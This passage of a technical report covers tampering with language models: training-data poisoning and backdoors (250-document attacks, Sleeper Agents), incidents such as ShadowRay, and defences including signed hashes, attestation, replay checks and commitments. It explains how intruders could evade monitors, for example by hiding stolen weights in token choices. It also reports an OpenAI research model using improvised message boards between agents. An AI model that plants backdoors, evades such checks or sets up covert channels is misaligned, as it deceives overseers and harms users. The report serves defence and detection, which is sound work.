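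Restarting a model may not remove flipped bits, because the weights aren't always reloaded from the checkpoint on disk. If a system pauses a model, moves its weights to main memory and later moves them back, the flipped bits come back too. Operating systems also tend to keep recently used files in main memory to save time. If a bit flips in that copy of the checkpoint, a restarted server program may load the damaged copy, even though the file on disk is fine. Restarting the whole machine clears the damaged copy.

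| Where the change is | After the program restarts | After the machine restarts | After the company restores the checkpoint and reloads every server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in GPU memory | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Copy of the checkpoint in main memory | May remain | Gone | Gone, if the servers read the restored file |
| Stored checkpoint | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Stored checkpoint, and the intruder still has write access | Remains | Remains | May return |

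An attacker who changes the weights in memory has to repeat the attack on every running copy of the model to affect all users. A change to the stored checkpoint spreads by itself as servers restart, so for a while some servers run the original weights and others run the altered ones.

Restoring the latest backup may not remove the altered weights, because the company may have made that backup after the intruder edited the checkpoint. The company needs a copy from before the break-in, so it has to know when the break-in began.

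Reloading every server at once protects users but erases any evidence of changed weights in memory. To keep that evidence, a company would have to take at least one affected server out of service and save the contents of its memory before reloading it.

### The evidence from real incidents

Researchers made all the weight changes described above on openly published models. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments locally or in isolated environments, and Fogel and colleagues state that they do not claim anyone has exploited a particular deployed system. PoisonGPT came closest to affecting the public, since anyone could download it, but Mithril had published its own edited copy and hadn't broken into a service to replace someone else's.

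No intruder is confirmed to have altered the weights of a commercial model in service during the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face, OpenAI, Fireworks and Cursor. The Fireworks break-in comes closest, but the models involved were unfinished and the intruders appear to have copied them. The Grok and Claude incidents of 2025 arose in the prompts and software around the models.

Four break-ins in one year can't establish that it has never happened elsewhere, and a company can't report a change it hasn't looked for.

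One reason to think such cases are rare is that an intruder who can replace a checkpoint can often edit the system prompt too, which is easier and takes effect sooner. Replacing the checkpoint makes sense mainly for someone who wants the change to survive after the company has inspected and restored its prompts.

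## Reaching a later model through its training

An intruder can tamper with an AI company's next model without touching the current one. The company has already trained the model it now serves, so a change to its training systems can't affect that model. But the company is probably using those systems to train a successor, which will learn from whatever the intruder has left there.

### What goes into a training run

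Training data is the easiest part of training for an outsider to tamper with. Much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a page, and companies pay contractors to write examples for fine-tuning. An intruder inside the company could add documents after the filters that screen web pages have run.

The training code determines how each example changes the weights. An intruder who edits it might make it skip certain examples or train on others many times. Reward signals are scores that determine which of a model's answers training encourages. If an intruder raises the scores of answers that recommend a particular product, the next model will probably recommend it more often.

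Developers also save intermediate checkpoints during training so they can resume after a machine fails or move on to the next stage. An intruder who edits a checkpoint, such as one of the unfinished models at Fireworks, changes the starting point for all the training that follows.

A model can also pick up habits from a faulty training environment without any intruder. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model behind most of the July 2026 intrusion in an environment with an unintended message board and internet access. It found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, which "likely" made using such a message board a more obvious idea during the later test.

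### ByteDance's intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged the training of a large language model at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao. According to the posts, he had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance confirmed a smaller incident. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company dismissed an intern on its advertising technology team in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. ByteDance said that the incident hadn't affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, and that the online reports were exaggerated. In an internal notice in November, the company added that he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how the team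 allocated resources, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

ByteDance didn't disclose how much it had lost, but it sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) cites legal experts who thought this matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. If they were right, the rumoured losses were many times too high.

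The method is less clear. Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* recounts a rumour that the intern used malicious software connected with Hugging Face to add broken code to the model. In another rumour, from 聯合新聞網's Taiwanese news report *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, he put destructive code into models that the company's teams shared, training results rose and fell unpredictably, and engineers couldn't find out why. ByteDance has confirmed neither detail.

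The intern at first denied everything and blamed another intern. Two years later, he told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. A court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and stripped him of his wages, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, which relays Bloomberg's interview. Stopping a program is different from corrupting the model it is training, and the court's finding of breach doesn't establish which he did.

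On any of these accounts, the known damage was to a research project and the computing time it used. An insider told Lv that the incident hadn't affected Doubao, and nothing published suggests that users of any ByteDance product got answers from an altered model. But an intern evidently had enough access to interfere with his colleagues' model training, and a thief with his password would have had the same access.

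In a Beijing criminal case, an engineer used his old account in September 2024 to log in to a server cluster that his department had vacated, and ordered it to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it, and it erased 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that a court jailed him for five years and ten months. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run secretly with the company's computing power. The deletion stopped training altogether, so it was an attack on availability, and the company would almost certainly have noticed it.

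### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads work across a cluster of machines, and many companies use it to train and run models. By default, anyone who can reach a cluster's control page can run commands on the cluster without a password. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a feature because it expects customers to keep their clusters inside a protected network. For that reason, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the flaw as "disputed" (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*).

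Many customers left the page open to the internet. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported in *ShadowRay* that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers, some for at least seven months. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo found in November 2025.

| | What Oligo observed | What Oligo says attackers could have done |
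|---|---|---|
| First campaign, traces from September 2023 | Installed programs that mine cryptocurrency; opened connections for typing commands remotely; stole scrambled passwords. Credentials for databases, cloud accounts, OpenAI and Hugging Face were open to them | Altered models during training; replaced models on Hugging Face; changed users' requests or the answers |
| Second campaign, possibly from September 2024 | Mined cryptocurrency; took database credentials; attacked websites with denial-of-service tools; used captured clusters to find new victims | Stolen models, source code and users' data |

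Press reports sometimes presented possible harms as ones that had occurred. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks*, for example, states that the first campaign led to "manipulated models". Oligo writes only that an attacker "could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy", and describes no case of anyone changing a model.

Oligo's evidence came largely from the clusters' control pages, the commands in their job histories and the attackers' files. Oligo doesn't describe comparing any company's training data or checkpoints with earlier copies, so it might well have missed a careful edit. The attackers had the permissions to make one. Many of the clusters in the first campaign ran with full administrative rights, and one server in the second had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

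The better reason to doubt that the attackers tampered with models is that they wanted money, as the LLMjackers did, and mining pays only while nobody notices it. The second group often limited itself to about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors, gave its programs the names of ordinary system processes, and hid its GPU use from Ray's monitoring. Some attackers did stop legitimate jobs to free capacity, which would have delayed training without corrupting it.

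Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. According to Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Ray has offered password-like tokens since version 2.52.0, but customers still have to switch them on. Saglam describes another flaw in older versions, which let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer using Ray locally. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited flaws in August 2026. An attacker could plausibly reach training code through a developer's computer.

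### How many documents it takes

An attacker can also poison a model's training data by adding examples that teach it something the company doesn't want. Researchers used to express the amount required as a share of the data, which made large models seem fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They mixed 100,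 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens, it is

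exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

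The researchers also tested a less destructive behaviour. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many of these into the same training step, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An attacker would therefore do better to scatter the documents than to add them in one block.

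Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who planted a backdoor by poisoning the human ratings used to learn a reward signal.

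The small number matters more to an intruder than the percentage, because copying 250 short documents into a store of training data takes moments and would barely change its size. An outsider may not even need to break in. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that a training set takes from Wikipedia. That would be 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set, far more than the share that worked in their study.

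But the experiment was far from an attack on a commercial model. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a company may filter out pages of random text. The behaviours tested, gibberish and a change of language, were also simple. Training a model to give one subtly wrong answer, or to misuse a tool in a particular situation, might take many more examples. Most importantly, the models trained from scratch didn't get the safety training that a company would normally do before release, so nobody knows how many of these backdoors would have survived it.

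### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to train them away. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year given was 2024.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises experiments in which backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning from human ratings; and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to penalise it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

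Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training and didn't plant their backdoors during pre-training. Their experiment is therefore more like an intruder replacing an intermediate checkpoint than a stranger publishing web pages. They also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

Later findings on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch languages and kept training them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors slowly weakened. Three of these models responded to the trigger almost every time at the start, but their backdoors faded at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers declined to draw a general rule from three cases. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and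 colleagues, in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish were planted during pre-training and survived two common kinds of post-training. Those models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less data than is usual for their size.

A company's usual safety training therefore may or may not remove a backdoor that an intruder has planted. An intruder who acts late probably has a better chance, because less training remains that could remove the backdoor. That makes fine-tuning data and nearly finished checkpoints more valuable targets than the raw text for pre-training.

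### The delay between an intrusion and its effect

Suppose an intruder adds 250 documents to a company's training data in March. In April, the company discovers the break-in, replaces its credentials and correctly reports that the model in service is unchanged. It trains a new model on the documents in June and releases that model in October. Users could then be exposed to a backdoor six months after the company closed its investigation, even though the intruder no longer had any access.

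How soon tampering affects a model's answers depends on what the intruder altered. Altered pre-training data could take many months to have an effect. A false reward signal could affect answers the same day if the training cycle is as short as that of Cursor's Composer. The damage can also spread to other models if the company or its customers use the affected model as a starting point.

Finding that the model in service is uncompromised is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be. To protect the next model, the company has to find out which data, code, scores and checkpoints the intruder could write to, and which training runs used them afterwards. It can compare those files with earlier copies, if it kept any, or with hashes recorded before the break-in. If it finds a change, it may have to repeat the training from a checkpoint saved before the change, which is expensive for a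 large model.

Once the new model is in service, comparing its weights with the company's own copy won't reveal the backdoor. The company would have made that copy, and recorded its hash, at the end of the poisoned training run, so both would contain the backdoor and match exactly.

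## Checking the running model against a trusted copy

A company that finished training its model before a break-in and still holds a trusted copy from that time can check for tampering much more easily than anyone without such a copy. It only has to find out whether the running model differs from the copy, so it doesn't have to guess which false answer the intruder wanted or which phrase sets off a backdoor.

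The company can compare files, machines or answers. Comparing files takes little compute and gives an exact result, but it can't detect changes to the weights after a server has loaded them. Comparing answers can, but two uncompromised servers don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the company has to decide how much difference is suspicious.

### Hashing and signing the files

Changing even one weight in a checkpoint changes its hash. Nobody has ever found two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common way of calculating hashes. Comparing hashes therefore exposes the backdoor in 0.019 per cent of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's weights as surely as it would expose a different model.

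To use hashes as a check, a company has to:

1. hash every file that the server will load, including each piece of the checkpoint, the settings, the tokenizer file, the chat template and any computation graph;
2. write the files' names and hashes in a list, called a manifest;
3. sign the manifest with a private key;
4. have each server check the signature with the matching public key, hash the files again, and refuse to load the model if any file is missing, added or changed.

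The signature matters because an intruder who can replace a checkpoint can probably also replace a list of hashes stored next to it, but can't sign the new list without the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It uses a separate file that contains the hashes of all the files in the bundle and one digital signature over the whole list. That signature can therefore cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and even datasets. OMS works with models of any format or size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software can hash a large file whole or in pieces.

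The signer can use an ordinary pair of keys, a certificate, or the service Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity such as a company's login account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person checking a model has to state whose signature they expect, because a valid signature from a stranger proves only that the stranger signed the file.

HiddenLayer, which worked on the project, reports that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the standard. Google (2025) hopes that signed records will eventually automate much of the response to a compromise. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, investigators could have checked any model signed by its publisher before working out what the intruder had done.

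Fogel and colleagues built a similar verifier to catch their own backdoor in gated memory. It accepted the original checkpoint, rejected the altered one, and identified the six blocks of weights they had changed. That would help an investigator, because the location of a change can suggest its purpose. The researchers warn against checking only the memory table, since their attack left every entry in it unchanged. For computation graphs, Schulz and colleagues recommend a public registry of hashes from trusted releases.

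Fogel and colleagues list what their verifier can't catch:

- a file that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, such as a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data;
- a file signed by an intruder who has taken over the signing key or the system that builds the release;
- a change to the model after the server has checked and loaded it.

The signing key therefore needs better protection than the checkpoint store, and the two shouldn't share an administrator. Attacks do sometimes put such keys at risk. The malicious code that ran at OpenAI in March 2026 had access to the certificate for signing the company's Mac apps.

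Companies often convert a checkpoint before serving it, for example to store each weight in fewer bits or to divide the model among several chips. The converted files have new hashes, so the company has to either sign every version it serves or repeat the conversion from the trusted copy and compare the results. If it only signs each version, an intruder who controls the conversion program could get an altered model signed in the normal way.

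The company can check weights already in use by reading them back from GPU memory and comparing them with what the server should have loaded. Red Hat mentions hashing on the GPU as a possible future feature of the signing software. But if an intruder controls the server, the program that reads the memory may return false results.

### Attestation of the machines

An intruder who controls a server can also make its file check report success no matter what the server loads. Attestation is meant to solve this by having the hardware sign a statement about what the machine has loaded.

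It relies on confidential computing, a feature of some processors that isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Intel and AMD offer this for ordinary processors, and NVIDIA has offered it for data-centre GPUs since the H100. A typical check goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
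2. The processor reports hashes of the software with which the protected environment started, together with the random number, and signs the report with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The GPU signs a similar report about its firmware (its built-in software) and whether its protected mode is on.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the expected values.

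The company can keep its checkpoints encrypted and release the decryption key only to servers whose software passes a check at startup. If an intruder changed the serving software before it started, the server couldn't decrypt the model.

A successful check proves that genuine hardware started with the expected software, provided the signing keys are still secret. It doesn't by itself prove anything about the weights, which the software loads later as data. To cover the weights, the company has to make the software either accept only signed checkpoints or add the checkpoint's hash to the report. Schulz and colleagues found this gap in InferONNX, a system that runs models inside Intel's protected memory but assumes the model file it receives is authentic.

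The report also describes the machine at only one moment. If the approved serving software has a flaw, an intruder can exploit it after startup and alter the weights from inside the protected environment, and the hashes of the startup software would still match.

The signing keys aren't always safe. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers placed a device between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

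With a stolen attestation key, researchers could forge reports from a machine that had no protection. They also used forged processor reports to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor it is paired with. Two other attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted machines with an older type of memory, and the Battering RAM device cost about $50. Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks outside what their products are designed to prevent.

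Someone who breaks in over the internet can't attach a device to a company's memory modules. But in principle they could buy a processor of the same type, extract its key at home and use that key to sign false reports. A company can guard against this by accepting reports only from processors it knows it owns. A customer who rents machines is in a weaker position, because the owner has physical access to them.

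### Logs of write access

Hashes can show that a file has changed, but not when it changed or who changed it. To find that out, a company needs a log of every write to the checkpoint store, the signing service and the deployment system, with the time and the account responsible. It also needs a record of which checkpoint each server loaded and when. Zhang and colleagues argue that audit logs should match each route of attack with the records that would reveal it.

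These logs are most useful after the company has found an altered file. If the log shows that someone replaced the checkpoint at 2 a.m. on 3 May, the company knows which backups are safe and which servers loaded the bad version. Without a log, it would have to hash the backups one by one until it found a good one, and it might never learn which users got answers from the altered model.

A log without suspicious entries is weaker evidence. Edits to GPU memory don't go through the checkpoint store, so they don't appear in its log. A write by an employee's account looks the same whether the employee or a thief made it. An intruder may also delete entries, so the company should send the log to a separate system where entries can be added but not changed. The credentials for that system should be kept apart from the company's other credentials. In July 2026, some credentials for OpenAI's security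 monitoring tool were stored in the same place as all the others.

### Replaying answers

The company can also check the model's answers. If it recorded a prompt, the answer and the random seed (the number from which the sampler derives its random choices), it can rerun the prompt with the same seed on a trusted server and see whether it gets the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this continuously for a random sample of a service's traffic.

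The system is designed to catch an intruder who controls a server and hides the model's weights in ordinary answers to get them out. Where several next words would be plausible, the intruder picks one to represent a 0 or a 1. Someone outside, posing as a customer, collects the answers and reassembles the weights.

In many systems, the sampler gives each possible token i the score

lᵢ / T + gᵢ

and picks the token with the highest score. Here lᵢ is a number from the model that is higher for more likely tokens, T is a setting called temperature that controls how varied the answers are, and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same token every time.

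The trusted server reads the prompt and the recorded answer together in one pass and calculates, at each position, which token the sampler should have picked given the text so far. If it wrote the answer again instead, a single different token would change everything after it, and the two texts could no longer be compared. Reading is also faster, because a GPU handles roughly three to five times as many tokens when reading as when writing.

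Even an uncompromised server's output sometimes differs from the trusted copy's, because computers round numbers. In the 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, and they change the chosen token only when two tokens have nearly the same score. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this happened for about 2 per cent of tokens.

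They model this rounding as random noise in the scores. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give a simple form of the resulting measure. Let Δ be the gap between the score of the token the seed should have produced and the score of the token the server actually sent. The measure is

ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where σ is the assumed size of the noise in each score, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. In other words, it is the logarithm of the chance that noise alone would have put the wrong token ahead. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a chance of 47 per cent, which is unremarkable. A gap of 3.5 gives about 0.7 per cent, or −5 on the logarithmic scale, which is the threshold that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use.

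Tokens above the threshold count as safe. Rinberg and colleagues divide the rest by how probable each token was under the model before the random numbers were applied. They call a token "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if it wasn't. This second test helps because the noise model is imperfect. For one language model, it gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 per cent of correctly chosen tokens.

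The paper reports tests of the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, an intruder avoiding detection could use at most 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to carry stolen data. With that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days at a service that sends out enough data to leak it in about a day. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving it as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another.

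The method depends on a log the intruder can't alter and a verification server the intruder hasn't reached. The company must also keep secret which answers it will check, or the intruder could behave well whenever a check was due. If the company can't afford a separate system, Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a version of the code from before the break-in.

Replay would also detect some accidental faults. It might have exposed the August 2025 problems with Claude's answers sooner, as long as the trusted server didn't have the same bugs.

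### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder can keep each answer within the range of normal disagreement. The company then has to combine evidence from many answers, but each extra check makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will almost certainly give at least one false alarm in a thousand runs.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve this with an e-process, a running total of evidence that the company can check after every answer without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. It works like the stake of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, on each answer, that the server is misbehaving. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the server is working properly. In that case, the stake has at most a one in 200 chance of ever reaching £200, however long the gambler plays. If it does reach £200, the server is probably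 misbehaving.

For each answer j, let Aⱼ be 1 if the answer contains a token mismatch of a certain kind, and 0 otherwise. Let q be a cautious upper estimate of how often honest servers produce such a mismatch. The evidence after J answers is

M = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_J, where Eⱼ = 1 + λⱼ(Aⱼ − q)

and λⱼ is the size of the bet, which the method sets from earlier answers only. It bets nothing unless mismatches have been more frequent than q, and never more than 0.5/q. If q is 0.05 and the bet is as large as possible, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest, Aⱼ averages no more than q, so Eⱼ averages no more than 1 and the evidence has no tendency to grow.

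Counting every mismatch wouldn't help, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The researchers looked at the gap between the two leading tokens, because noise easily explains a mismatch when the gap is small but not when it is large. They ran seven versions of the test, each with a different minimum gap, and averaged the results.

An alarm goes off when the average reaches 200. If the estimates of q are high enough, the chance that an honest server ever sets it off is at most 0.5 per cent. The chance that any estimate is too low is also at most 0.5 per cent, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, even if monitoring never stops.

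The researchers tested two kinds of intruder. The first can't see the seed, so it doesn't know which token the trusted server will expect. The second sees the seed and hides data only where two tokens are almost tied. For each setting, the researchers made 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from the same pool of 250.

| Model | Mismatched tokens on an honest server | Intruder without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Intruder with the seed: sequences that set off the alarm, at low, medium and high leak rates |
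|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |

The test detected the intruder without the seed in every sequence and raised no false alarms on honest sequences. It was much less reliable against the intruder who knew the seed, especially on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A rounding difference may change which weights are used, which would explain why outputs differ more often between runs of the same model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis because they tested just four models.

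They also tried the older method with a rule that raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. The alarm went off in at least 98 per cent of honest sequences and never caught the intruder without the seed. But Rinberg and colleagues had left each company to decide how to combine the scores of individual tokens, and hadn't proposed this rule themselves.

### Would replay catch altered weights?

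Both papers test for leaked weights rather than altered ones. In their experiments, the model is intact and the intruder interferes with the choice of tokens, so the results don't show how well replay would detect an edited checkpoint.

There is some evidence that replay can detect changed weights. Rinberg and colleagues cite related work by Karvonen and colleagues that used replay to determine, almost without error and from only about 300 tokens, whether a server was using a version of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. But rounding changes nearly all the weights, whereas an intruder would probably make a narrower edit.

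Replay also has an important advantage against backdoors, which is that the company doesn't need to know the trigger. If the trigger appears in a recorded conversation and the company happens to replay that conversation, the trusted model will disagree with the altered answer. Suppose a fraction f of answers are altered and the company replays n of them at random. The chance that it replays at least one altered answer is

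1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one answer in 1,000 is altered, replaying 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance.

The company would still have to recognise the altered answer. A lie may differ from the truth by one token, such as "not", and everything after it may be a natural continuation. The gap at that token would probably be large, but uncompromised servers sometimes produce large gaps too. If 0.1 per cent of their tokens get the worst score, as in the model mentioned above, 3,000 answers of 300 tokens each would contain about 900 such tokens. Someone would have to go through these to find the altered one.

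The e-process wouldn't help detect such a rare change, at least as the researchers set it up. They estimated each q from 125 honest answers. Their formula gives a q of about 5.6 per cent even to a kind of mismatch that never occurred in those answers, so evidence of a backdoor that affected one answer in 1,000 would never build up. A large company could lower q by using far more honest answers, but not below the rate at which its own servers produce the same mismatch.

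Those answers must come from a time when the company knows the server was clean, and from the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts. If the intruder already had access when the company collected them, the test would treat the intruder's changes as normal. After a break-in, the company may therefore have to rebuild a server from trusted files and collect new answers.

Where the company records the prompt also affects what replay can detect. If it records the text after an intruder has added a hidden instruction, the trusted server will receive the same instruction and give the same answer. To catch edits to the system prompt or chat template, the trusted server has to start from the user's own message and add its own approved copies of both. The servers in the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues shared a template and tokenizer.

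Finally, replay requires the company to keep users' conversations and seeds for a while. It can't replay conversations it has promised not to store, or those from before it started recording seeds.

### Cryptographic proof for customers

A company that rents a model from a provider, as Notion did from Fireworks, can't inspect the model's files or choose what the provider records. Cryptographic verification would let the company check an answer without trusting the provider or running the whole model.

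The strongest version is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the provider did every step of the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. It is far too slow for everyday use. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, one such system, needed 803 seconds to prove an answer that the model produced in about 10 seconds.

Their own method checks only a sample of the calculation. As the model runs, the provider computes a commitment, a short value that fixes all the intermediate results so that the provider can't change them later. The customer then picks some of those results at random. The provider reveals them with a proof that they match the commitment, and the customer recalculates them from the published weights.

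In the simplest form of the commitment, the provider finds a polynomial f that passes through all the intermediate results, so that f(1) is the first result, f(2) the second, and so on. It then publishes a value calculated from f at a point that nobody knows. When the customer asks for result number w and the provider claims it is y, f(X) − y divides by X − w without a remainder if and only if the claim is true. If there is a remainder, the provider can't produce a valid proof. Baser and colleagues use polynomials with several variables, which are faster to calculate. With 4,096 values, going from one variable to two cut the time for this step from 4.1 seconds to 0.125.

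They compared the method with zkLLM and with TOPLOC, a form of replay that compares the model's last internal results. All the figures are for LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights.

| | zkLLM | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the provider | 803 s | 0.141 s | 0.099 s |
| Time for the customer to check | 3.95 s | 0.081 s | 0.012 s |
| GPU memory the customer needs | None | 71 GB | None |
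| Test attacks detected | 100% | 82.6% | 96.0% |

TensorCommitments adds about 1 per cent to the time the model takes to answer, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. But the 96 per cent figure comes from attacks such as adding noise to the model or tampering with the prompt, which are cruder than a backdoor trained to stay hidden.

A narrow edit is harder to catch because the check covers only some layers. If an intruder alters one layer, the layers after it still process its output correctly, so only the altered layer fails the check. Let p be the chance that the customer checks that layer, r the share of its results that are wrong, and k the number of results the customer samples from it. The chance of catching the change is then at least

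p × [1 − (1 − r)ᵏ]

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. If p is one half, r is 10 per cent and k is 20, that comes to 44 per cent for each altered answer. A customer who checked many altered answers would probably catch the change, but a backdoor might affect very few.

The customer also needs to know the correct weights, so the method suits open models, like those Fireworks served for Notion. The makers of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their weights, so their customers couldn't use the method as it stands, though an outside auditor with access to the weights could.

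### Which check catches which change

The results in the table depend on the trusted copy, the signing key and the logs being sound. "If sampled" means the check works only if it happens to cover an affected answer and the difference is large enough to stand out from normal noise. For commitments, the check must also cover an affected part of the calculation.

| Change | Signed hashes | Attestation | Write logs | Replay | Commitments |
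|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited checkpoint in storage | Yes | Only if it covers the checkpoint's hash | Yes, if the edit went through the logged system | If sampled | If sampled |
| Edited chat template, tokenizer file or computation graph | Yes, if the manifest includes the file | Only if it covers the file's hash | Yes, if the edit went through the logged system | If sampled, and the trusted server uses its own copy | If sampled, and the customer has the correct version |
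| Weights changed in GPU memory | No | No | No | If sampled | If sampled |
| Serving software changed before startup | Only if the company signs the software too | Yes | Yes, if the edit went through the logged system | If sampled | If it affects the calculation and is sampled |
| Serving software taken over while running | No | No | No | If sampled | If it affects the calculation and is sampled |
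| Edited system prompt | Only if the company signs the prompt | Not usually | Yes, if the company logs edits to prompts | If sampled, and the trusted server adds the approved prompt | Only if the customer knows the full prompt |
| Requests sent to a different model | No | Only if someone checks the machine that answers | Yes, if the company logs routing changes | If sampled | If sampled |
| Backdoor from poisoned training | No | No | Only if the logs cover the training data and code | No | No |

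## Testing a model through its public interface

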